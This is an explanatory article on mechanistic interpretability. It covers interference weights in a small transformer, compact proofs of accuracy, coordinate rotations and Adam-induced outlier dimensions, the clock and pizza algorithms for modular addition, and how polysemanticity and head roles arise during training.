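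*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that interference acts like noise when features are sparse and only weakly correlated, but can help when they tend to occur together. If the features vary along no more independent directions than the model has dimensions, the overlap between two features can match their correlation, and each then contributes the right amount to the other's reconstruction. A weight that comes from this helpful overlap counts as real under the definition based on loss.

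### Virtual weights in a one-layer language model

Researchers know the true connections in a toy model because they chose them, but nobody knows those in a language model. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) therefore uses the definition based on loss. It studies a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. The model has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no layer normalization, so each virtual weight is an exact product of matrices.

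Tokens and logits need no interpretation, but the MLP neurons are polysemantic. Turner and colleagues replaced them with a *transcoder*, a separately trained network that predicts the MLP's output from its input using a larger number of sparse features (4,096 here). They then wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits. The model can process texts of up to 1,024 tokens, so there are 5,120 possible tokens and positions in all.

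| Connection | Number of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit, directly | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to feature, directly | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Token or position to logit, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to feature, through one of four heads | 83.9 million |
| Attention score between two tokens or positions, in one of four heads | 104.9 million |

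The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, this expanded model gives exactly the same output as the original.

One of the researchers' examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", a chemical that carries signals between nerves and muscles. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to a logit raises the logit of "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the prediction, it increases the loss. If training could have adjusted this virtual weight separately, nothing would have pushed it to become large.

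The model still gets the right answer because several paths add to the same logits. The direct path from the current token ranks " Mrs" first, the attention path ranks "ely" first and the MLP path ranks "ATION" first, but "E" is the one token that all three score fairly highly.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured how much a virtual weight matters in two ways. Its *effectiveness* is the size of its effect on the model's predictions. They estimate the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ that leads to the logit of token $j$, the estimate is

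$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, E\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p_j$ is the predicted probability of token $j$. For a direct connection between tokens, $s$ is 1 when the source token is present and 0 otherwise.

A large weight can have very little effect if its target token is implausible. Suppose a weight of 3 leads to a token with a probability of 0.00001, and a weight of 1 leads to a token with a probability of 0.1. The second weight is about 1,000 times as effective, although it is a third of the size. In the real model, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the leading tokens were all upper-case endings that could plausibly follow "IN".

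The *helpfulness* of a weight is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove it. For a weight to a logit, the exact value is

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = E\left[\log\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + s w\, \mathbf{1}_{j=t}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{j=t}$ is 1 if $j$ is the actual next token and 0 otherwise. For a positive weight, the first term is negative, because the weight takes probability from the other tokens. The second term makes up for this only when $j$ really comes next. For "IN" and "utions", that never happens, so the result can only be negative.

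Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. If a weight of 1 leads to a token with a probability of 0.1, the weight adds about 0.065 to the loss when another token comes next and subtracts about 0.935 when that token does. At that probability, the weight is helpful on average if its token comes next more than 6.5% of the time. Because the gains and losses nearly cancel for many weights, the researchers needed up to a billion tokens to tell whether a weight was helpful. They calculated effectiveness for all 331 million weights, but helpfulness only for samples of them.

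Large weights were not always useful. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights were very helpful. A feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages had its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens, and these were harmful or did almost nothing. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic-script tokens down the list but left some harmful weights near the top.

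Another feature responds to line breaks in code. Its largest positive weights come from token positions, but position has little net effect on it, because position also reaches the feature through attention and the two contributions almost cancel. The most effective weights are negative ones from spaces and other whitespace. The surrounding code raises the feature's activation through attention, and the negative weights keep it from responding to whitespace other than line breaks.

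To see how the two measures are related, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from all six groups. The least effective had almost no influence on the loss, the moderately effective were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every group, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training is much more likely to correct a harmful weight that changes the predictions a lot than one that barely changes them.

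### Why pruning didn't leave a short program

Turner and colleagues then removed the virtual weights in order, from least to most effective, and measured the loss in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Removing 45% of the weights raised the loss by 0.00015 nats, removing 70% raised it by 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The complete model's loss was 3.38, and a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 8.32, so the increase from removing 85% of the weights was only 1.4% of the difference between the two. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss much more.

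But 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1%, which is close to the original number of parameters, the model performed much worse.

A better way of choosing weights probably wouldn't solve this. In a sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% did nothing. Many averages were too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but even without these, tens of percent of the weights were helpful. If that holds for the whole model, someone who removed all the interference and nothing else would still have tens of millions of connections to understand.

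Keeping every helpful weight is a strict requirement, because some help very little. In the sample, 2.43% of the weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. In the whole model, 2.43% would be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the original number of parameters. These estimates assume that the effects of individual weights add up, which they need not do when many weights are removed together. The harmful weights in the sample added up to less than a tenth of the helpful total, so interference makes the connections harder to read without reducing the model's accuracy much.

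Turner and colleagues favor the explanation that they wrote the model in the wrong basis. A basis here is the set of units that the virtual weights connect, in this case tokens, positions, features and logits. Suppose a model has learned that tokens that end a word tend to precede tokens that begin one, and there are 1,000 tokens of each kind. This rule takes a million weights when written in tokens, and all of them may be helpful. If each kind of token has its own unit, the rule takes one weight, plus 2,000 more to assign the tokens to their units. The features were not ideal either, because several were polysemantic, and the four heads probably were too.

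To test this explanation, researchers could rewrite the same model in a different basis and repeat the measurements. In a better basis, they could discard the vast majority of weights as ineffective or harmful without raising the loss, leaving a small set of helpful ones. Nobody has found such a basis for this model, and there may not be one, because much of what a one-layer model learns is which tokens tend to follow which, and that information may have no short description. Splitting the parameters into simpler pieces, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, wouldn't remove the interference by itself, since information still passes between the pieces through the residual stream.

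Turner and colleagues trained the model without weight decay, so the training objective did not favor shrinking ineffective weights. The loss was also still falling when training stopped. Both could have left more ineffective weights than a typical language model has, but the study has no comparison model to measure the difference. Weight decay might also change which kind of overlap a model learns. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* points out that storing sparse features and filtering out the interference takes more total weight as the number of features grows, so weight decay penalizes that arrangement more.

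### How unstructured noise weakens a proof

Thousands of tiny unwanted weights may not matter when a researcher only wants to explain a model's average behavior, but a proof about the model's accuracy has to allow for their worst possible combined effect. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much this weakens such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head, no MLP layer and 32 dimensions, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

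In this simple algorithm, the head attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. When a number increases by one, its attention weight relative to the others grows by a factor of about 3.4.

Running the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy, but takes about 141 trillion arithmetic operations. A *compact proof* uses an explanation of the model to reach a guarantee with less computation. The explanation gives a simplified model, and the proof assumes worst-case values for everything the explanation leaves out. Causal scrubbing instead replaces the unexplained parts with values from a random input, so an explanation can pass that test even if the parts it leaves out could cause errors in rare combinations.

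Gross and colleagues reduced the work to about 34 million operations by treating attention, copying and the direct path from the last number separately. They could then guarantee an average accuracy of at least 95.3% across the models. Using more of the explanation reduced the work to about 2 million operations, but the guarantee fell to 70.2%. The shortest proofs guaranteed only about 28%. The models' true accuracy was the same in every case.

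The difficulty is clearest in the table of attention scores, which is the product of four matrices. Nearly all of the table follows a single pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. After removing this pattern and a few smaller ones, Gross and colleagues found no structure in what remained. In their main model, this noise could change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. This is small compared with the effect of increasing a number by one, which raises its score by about 7.

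But they had to multiply the four matrices to find the figure of 1.85, and a short proof is supposed to avoid that multiplication. They compared that figure with several upper limits.

| How to limit the noise | Largest possible change in a score difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and inspect every entry | 1.85 |
| Multiply them and use the largest singular value of the product | 10.7 |
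| Use the largest singular value of each matrix | 43 |
| Use the Frobenius norm of each matrix | 2,732 |

The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For the four noise matrices, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30. The product of the matrices could stretch a vector that much only if each matrix sent the vector it stretches most into the direction that the next matrix stretches most. In this model the directions don't line up, and the product's largest singular value is about 7.6. The researchers could show this only by multiplying the matrices.

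With a limit of 43, the noise could cancel the advantage of a number larger by six, and with a limit of 2,732 it could reverse the order of 0 and 63. A better method, which looks at differences within each row, brought the limit below 8 without multiplying everything out. Gross and colleagues used it to guarantee an accuracy of 63.5% for their main model. A faster version raised the limit to 97, and the guarantee dropped to 29.3%.

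Some researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors fail to add up in a trained network. One possible response is to estimate the errors' typical effect instead of seeking worst-case guarantees. When the researchers compared models using the same kind of proof, models whose attention scores followed a single pattern more closely tended to have better guarantees.

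Some of the noise in these models may arise because the copying and attention tables share embeddings, rather than from a shortage of dimensions. The copying table has to represent 64 numbers through 32 dimensions, so it can't be exact. The attention table only has to rank the numbers by size, which one dimension can do. But the differences between embeddings that help the model tell numbers apart when copying may also affect the attention scores.

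### Later work on guarantees

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, compared trained networks with idealized ones. The trained networks had one hidden layer and learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. For each trained network, the researchers used their explanation to build an idealized network that follows the algorithm exactly, then calculated how much higher its output is for the correct answer than for the next best. They also calculated an upper limit on how far the trained network's outputs could differ from the idealized network's. Wherever the lead is larger than that limit, the trained network must also be right.

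The proof guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for about half of 100 networks and 0% for most of the rest, although all 100 had essentially perfect accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor guarantees did not follow the explanation. In some, a vector that should be constant across a circuit varied from neuron to neuron. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. Others lacked some of the neurons that the algorithm requires. Excluding both kinds of network raised the average guarantee from 50.4% to 91.7%. A weak guarantee can therefore mean that a network departs from the explanation, but it can also result from a loose proof.

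In a deeper network, errors can grow from layer to layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features for many layers. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ limits the error in the features' description of one layer, the limit for the next layer is

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l,$$

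where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, and $\tau_l$ is the new error from describing that layer. If every layer could double an error, an error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10 after ten layers, even without any new errors.

Part of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron. The proof is short if it treats one feature as determining each neuron's activation and counts the others as error. In a small model that writes children's stories, the largest feature supplied on average only 30% of a neuron's input from features. The researchers trained new crosscoders with a penalty on the other features, which raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the model's activations. The model did not change, so the improvement came entirely from a better choice of features. The resulting proofs are useful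 for a single MLP layer but still guarantee nothing about the whole model.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated upper limits on the difference between parts of GPT-2 and the sparse autoencoders and transcoders used to interpret them. The limits cover all inputs produced by replacing words with synonyms, and everything in between. They grew in later layers, but so did the largest differences the researchers found by searching for bad inputs, so loose proofs can't fully explain the increase. Training a sparse autoencoder to do well on these inputs reduced its proven limit by about 90%. But their method can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so they constructed a new set at each layer and did not have to account for errors accumulating between layers.

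## Rotation as a choice of coordinates and as a computation

Interference weights affect what a network computes, whatever coordinates a researcher uses to describe it, but some of the other disorder in trained weights disappears with a change of coordinates. A rotation, which changes directions but keeps lengths and angles, can be such a change of coordinates. It can also be an operation the network performs on its activations, and in some networks that operation is the algorithm.

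### The same head in different coordinates

Suppose a head has two query and key dimensions and has to match two features, each with itself, giving the first feature twice the weight of the second. A programmer might choose

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now rotate the queries and the keys by the same angle, about 53°, using the matrix $R$:

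$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad RW_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad RW_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -0.8 \\ 1.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every weight is now nonzero, and each dimension seems to mix the two features. But the attention scores depend only on the product of the two matrices, and $R^T R$ is the identity, so

$$(RW_Q)^T (RW_K) = W_Q^T R^T R\, W_K = W_Q^T W_K.$$

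If the queries and keys are rotated together, the head gives every pair of tokens the same score as before. The values can also be rotated without changing the head's output, because the output matrix can undo the rotation. Someone comparing a trained head with an ideal one should therefore compare the products $W_Q^T W_K$ and $W_O W_V$, not the four separate matrices.

Other parts of a transformer limit this freedom. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If you first rotate (1, −1) by a quarter turn, you get (1, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because the rotation doesn't cancel, the coordinates of an MLP layer's neurons are not arbitrary.

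Rotary position codes, which many language models use, split each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for different pairs. Applying the same extra rotation to one pair in both queries and keys leaves the attention scores unchanged, because rotations in a plane can be applied in any order. A rotation that mixes pairs with different speeds generally changes the scores. Standard layer normalization also depends on the choice of coordinates, because it subtracts their average and gives each one its own learned scale, but a variant that divides by the root mean square and uses a single scale does not.

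### How the optimizer picks out coordinates

The coordinates of the residual stream differ in large trained transformers, although by this reasoning they should all look alike. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters (*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, 2023). In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates produced such outliers.

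The researchers measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like samples from a normal distribution. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

They then tested possible causes. Replacing layer normalization with a variant that has no preferred coordinates did not remove the outliers. Rounding errors were also an unlikely cause, because rotating the weights of a trained model hardly changed its loss. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original, and its residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, so the model evidently did not need preferred coordinates in the stream. However, the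 outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their computations. The researchers provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into weight changes.

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam also divides each weight's change by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so on the first step every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about the same amount. A gradient of (5, 0) gives a step along (1, 0). Rotating the gradient by 53° to (3, 4) rotates Adam's step by only 45°, to point along (1, 1), and makes it longer. Adam therefore treats the coordinate directions differently from other directions, although the loss does not.

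Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, tested this explanation by training the same 12-million-parameter language model with each optimizer. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the normal value. With SGD, it stayed near the normal value throughout, though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a version of Adam that calculates its averages in rotated coordinates, and this version also effectively eliminated the outliers. These experiments are strong evidence that Adam is the main cause.

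Adam does train better in some coordinates than in others. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains worse after a random rotation of all the parameters together, and that the harm is smaller when each layer's parameters are rotated separately. Rotating all the parameters together is a much broader change than rotating the residual stream.

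The choice of coordinates can also affect which solution the network learns. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function. Singh removed the biases and the query and key normalization so that a rotation would cancel exactly, then rotated every head's queries and keys together in one network of each pair. With SGD, the two networks stayed the same apart from rounding error. With Adam, they differed from the first step, and by the end of training their products $W_Q^T W_K$ were 56% apart. Since these products don't depend on the head's internal coordinates, the two networks had learned different attention weights, not just the same weights in different coordinates.

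Adam also spread its changes to these products over more directions, with an average effective rank of 17.1 compared with 12.3 for SGD. A higher rank makes a head's weights harder to summarize, but it doesn't mean the head has gained unrelated functions.

### Moving information to another subspace

So far, rotation has been a choice of coordinates, but a network can also rotate its activations as part of its computation. The induction circuit needs something like this, because the previous-token head writes each token's identity into the residual stream at the next token's position, where that next token's own identity is already stored.

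Suppose the stream has four dimensions, and that the embedding of "urs" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and that of "ley" is (0, 1, 0, 0). If the previous-token head copied "urs" to the position of "ley" without changing it, the stream there would hold (1, 1, 0, 0). A later head could not tell which token was the current one. The previous-token head can avoid this by moving the first two coordinates to the last two:

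$$W_O W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the 2-by-2 identity matrix. The stream at "ley" then holds (0, 1, 1, 0), with the current token in the first two coordinates and the previous one in the last two. This matrix performs half of a quarter turn. The full turn would also move the last two coordinates into the first two, with their signs reversed. The mark for "urs" is at right angles to the embedding of "urs", so a researcher who expects a copy to look like the original would conclude that the head had not copied anything.

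A shift of position can also be a rotation. Some transformers encode position $t$ with pairs of coordinates $(\cos \omega t, \sin \omega t)$, where each pair has its own speed $\omega$. Moving back one place then means rotating each pair by $-\omega$, whatever the starting position. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's QK circuit can include such a rotation, which makes the head attend to the token at a fixed distance, such as one token back.

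*Induction heads*, an illustrated guide to the circuit, shows how the second induction algorithm, which relies on stored positions, uses such a shift. At the second "urs", an earlier head finds the first "urs" and copies its position instead of its identity. A later head shifts that position by one and attends to "ley". The earlier head's output goes into the later head's query, whereas in the standard circuit it goes into the key. This version seems to form less easily than the standard one.

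### The eigenvalue test for copying

Researchers need a way to recognize copying without reading billions of entries in a table. In their work on small transformers, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues. If multiplying a vector by a matrix only rescales the vector, the vector is an eigenvector and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For a head's table $U W_{OV} E$, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. The combination might be all plural words, or different spellings of one word. A simple score for the whole table is

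$$s = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. It is 1 if they are all positive and −1 if they are all negative. For a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common, so the score is close to zero. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy by this test. In a two-layer model, the induction heads had mostly positive eigenvalues both in this table and in the one that matches current tokens with marks.

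A low score does not mean that a matrix destroys information. A quarter turn in the plane,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

has eigenvalues $i$ and $-i$. They add up to zero, so the score is zero, although turning back a quarter turn recovers the input exactly. A rotation by an angle $\theta$ has a score of $\cos\theta$, which is 0.5 at 60° and −1 for a half turn.

The previous-token head in the example above is even harder to score, because all its eigenvalues are zero and the score is undefined. In a trained model, small irrelevant weights could then determine the result. Recognizing such a head's contribution requires testing the whole path through the later head that reads the mark. For example, if one head makes a quarter turn and the next reverses it, each step scores zero but the two together score 1.

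A high score can be misleading too. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 3, so its score is 1, but the −1 on the diagonal means that the second token lowers its own logit. This can happen because the eigenvectors are not at right angles. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal, so a positive sum shows only that tokens raise their own logits on average. The score also contains no information about where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues treat it as strong evidence of copying rather than proof, and they found that it agreed with their inspection of the weights.

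### Adding by combining angles

In some networks, rotation is the whole algorithm. The best-known example is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, as a 12-hour clock does when 10 + 5 gives 3. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer that had learned to add whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113.

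A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more. The network instead represents each number as an angle. It uses several frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, which place the numbers around a circle in different orders.

1. The embedding represents $a$ by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and $b$ in the same way.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, $w_k(a+b)$. The cosine, for example, is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.
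3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights rotate the result back by the angle of $c$, which gives $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This is largest when $c$ is the right answer.
4. The network adds up these values over all its frequencies to get the logit of $c$.

The fourth step is necessary because a single frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbors on the circle. At any one frequency, the right answer gets a value of 1 and some wrong answer gets 0.998. The right answer has different neighbors at different frequencies, so summing over frequencies separates it from the wrong answers much more clearly.

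The main network used five frequencies. Functions of the form $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ at these frequencies explained 95% of the variation in its logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits substantially hurt performance, but removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Most neurons also each followed a single frequency. This structure is hard to see in the individual weights, but a Fourier transform, which rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of waves, reduces them to a few large entries.

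*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) suggests why circles appear. If a network has learned an operation in which the order and grouping of the numbers don't matter, and its embeddings lie along a continuous loop, they should form a closed helix, which is a circle wound through several dimensions.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks with circular embeddings could add in more than one way. The paper calls the method above the *clock*. The clock has to multiply functions of $a$ by functions of $b$, which attention can do because it multiplies attention weights by values. When the researchers fixed the attention weights, the network used a different method, the *pizza*.

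The pizza algorithm starts with the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 12 and 4 also lies toward 2, while the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies opposite, toward 8. Every pair that adds up to 4 modulo 12 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so the network only needs to identify the midpoint's line to find the sum.

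It does this with absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute. The midpoint's angle is half the angle of the sum, or exactly opposite that. Since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is approximately $\cos 2t$, combining absolute values doubles the angle and gives the same result for opposite directions. The two methods produce these logits:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

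The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the center. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, so the pair 1 and 7 has the same midpoint as the pair 2 and 8, even though their sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another. A pizza network that added modulo 59 got only 32.8% of the answers right with just one of its circles.

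Zhong and colleagues compared the network's logits with both formulas for each of its three main circles. The clock formula explained about 75% of the variation and the pizza formula about 99%. Someone who assumed the clock was the ideal algorithm would have attributed the remaining quarter to noise or other functions, when most of it came from a different method of addition.

### One algorithm or several

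Later work suggests that the clock and the pizza are less different than they seemed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, although several numbers meet each condition alone. Each frequency in the networks similarly favors a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and combining the frequencies singles out the answer. This works even for prime moduli, where exact remainder groups don't exist. The number of frequencies the networks learned grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

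At this level of description, the clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out the same plan, but their internal steps could still differ, since a sufficiently general plan can cover very different mechanisms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, therefore compared the inputs to the first layer of neurons in a clock network and a pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. For the neurons of one frequency, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in both networks, and in both the points filled a disc, as expected for the pizza, rather than forming the circle expected for a pure clock.

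They found nearly the same pattern in hundreds of other networks and concluded that the pure clock doesn't arise naturally in this setting. Later layers can turn the disc into something close to a circle, so this result is consistent with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the angle of the sum can be read from the neurons' outputs. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured between their networks are real, but they may be differences of degree within one family of solutions.

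He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how neurons that are individually inaccurate can add correctly as a group. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron had a single frequency $w$ and a phase $\varphi$, which is the angle at which its wave starts, and its output weights had twice that phase. If a neuron squares its input, which is easier to analyze than a ReLU, its contribution to the logit of $c$ is

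$$\left[\cos(wa+\varphi) + \cos(wb+\varphi)\right]^2 \cos(wc+2\varphi).$$

For one neuron, this includes terms that have nothing to do with the right answer. But the phases of the neurons with a given frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle, and averaging over all phases leaves

$$\cos^2\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The unwanted phase-dependent terms cancel, leaving the pizza formula with its first factor squared. If the network uses all frequencies equally, the sum is highest at $a+b$, with two false peaks half as high at $2a$ and $2b$. A researcher who examined one neuron might mistake its extra terms for interference or a second function, although they disappear when the neurons are combined.

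Large language models also seem to use circles for ordinary addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three models represent numbers as helices and build a helix for the sum, and presents this as compelling evidence that they use the clock algorithm. But the pizza algorithm also ends with the sum represented as an angle, so the helix is good evidence that the models add by combining angles, but weaker evidence of which nonlinear steps they use.

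Choosing a better ideal doesn't explain everything in these networks. The embedding that Nanda and colleagues studied contained a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly used. The pizza network had three additional circles, suited to the pairs that its main circles handled badly, but these gave only 16.7% accuracy by themselves, compared with 99.7% for the main three. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles were useful early in training and that weight decay later reduced their role. They found circular embeddings in only about a third of their one-layer transformers and about a tenth of the deeper ones. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add. McCracken and colleagues' account may cover some of them, because it is based on neurons rather than embeddings.

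## How components gain and change functions during training

The extra circles in the pizza network suggest that a network's final weights depend on how training went as well as on what the task requires. Chance also affects the weights, and two unrelated features can end up in the same neuron even when the network has enough neurons to represent them separately.

### Sharing a neuron by chance

A network starts with random weights, so every neuron responds slightly more to some features than to others. Training strengthens these accidental preferences, so a neuron that starts out as the best match for both dogs and airplanes may end up representing both. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte et al. call this *incidental polysemanticity*.

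*Incidental polysemanticity*, a report on the same research, works this out in a toy model. The model resembles the one that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition, but it has $n$ features and at least as many neurons, $m$. Each feature $i$ has a weight $W_{ik}$ to every neuron $k$. Training pulls the vector $W_i$ toward a length of 1, while an L1 penalty, a cost proportional to the size of the activations, pushes every nonzero weight toward zero with the same force $\lambda$. Leaving aside constant factors and the interference between features, the size of each weight changes at the rate

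$$\frac{d|W_{ik}|}{dt} = \left(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2\right)|W_{ik}| - \lambda.$$

The first term is larger for larger weights, but the second is the same for all weights. Weights above $\lambda/(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)$ therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. This threshold rises as the vector approaches length 1, until only one neuron represents the feature, most likely the one that started with the largest weight.

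Whichever neuron starts out strongest for one feature, the chance that the same neuron is strongest for another feature is $1/m$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{m} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

For example, 256 features form 32,640 pairs, so with 1,024 neurons, about 32 pairs (32,640/1,024) share a neuron at first, even though there are four neurons for every feature. In about half of these pairs, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere until at least one of them is no longer represented by the neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite, so the ReLU at the output removes the interference and the features can share the neuron permanently. That leaves about 16 polysemantic neurons. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this estimate.

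Doubling the number of neurons only halves the number of collisions. A network with 256 features would need about 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number of polysemantic neurons down to one, even though 256 neurons would be enough to give each feature its own dimension.

The calculation depends on some unusual conditions. Each input contained only one feature, so sharing a neuron never caused an error that training would correct by separating the features. One reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features often occurred together. The researchers agreed that this needed testing, but replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together. The calculation also depends on the L1 penalty, which favors representing each feature with a single neuron. Few networks are trained with this penalty, but Lecomte et al. found that noise in the neurons can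 have a similar effect.

Shi and colleagues note that researchers have seen this mechanism in trained models as well as in simplified theory, but that one can't tell from a neuron's responses alone whether chance or scarcity caused the mixing. Researchers don't yet know how much of the polysemanticity in language models arises by chance. Polysemanticity that does arise this way widens the gap between the trained neuron and its ideal, but the neuron need not change its function during training, because it was already partly aligned with both features at the start.

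### Heads change while the algorithm stays

Other components do change their roles, sometimes long after a circuit has formed. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. Each Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training. For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the researchers searched each checkpoint for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four tasks, including the one about who John gave the drink to.

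In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 began copying the correct name to the output after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head lost its successor behavior toward the end of training, just as a head six layers later showed more of it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first identified the three steps of the indirect-object circuit at the end of training. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the correct name or suppresses the repeated one. For each step, the researchers measured what share of the relevant effect came from the expected heads. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They did not shift dramatically in any model, from 160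 million to 2.8 billion parameters, when individual heads changed roles.

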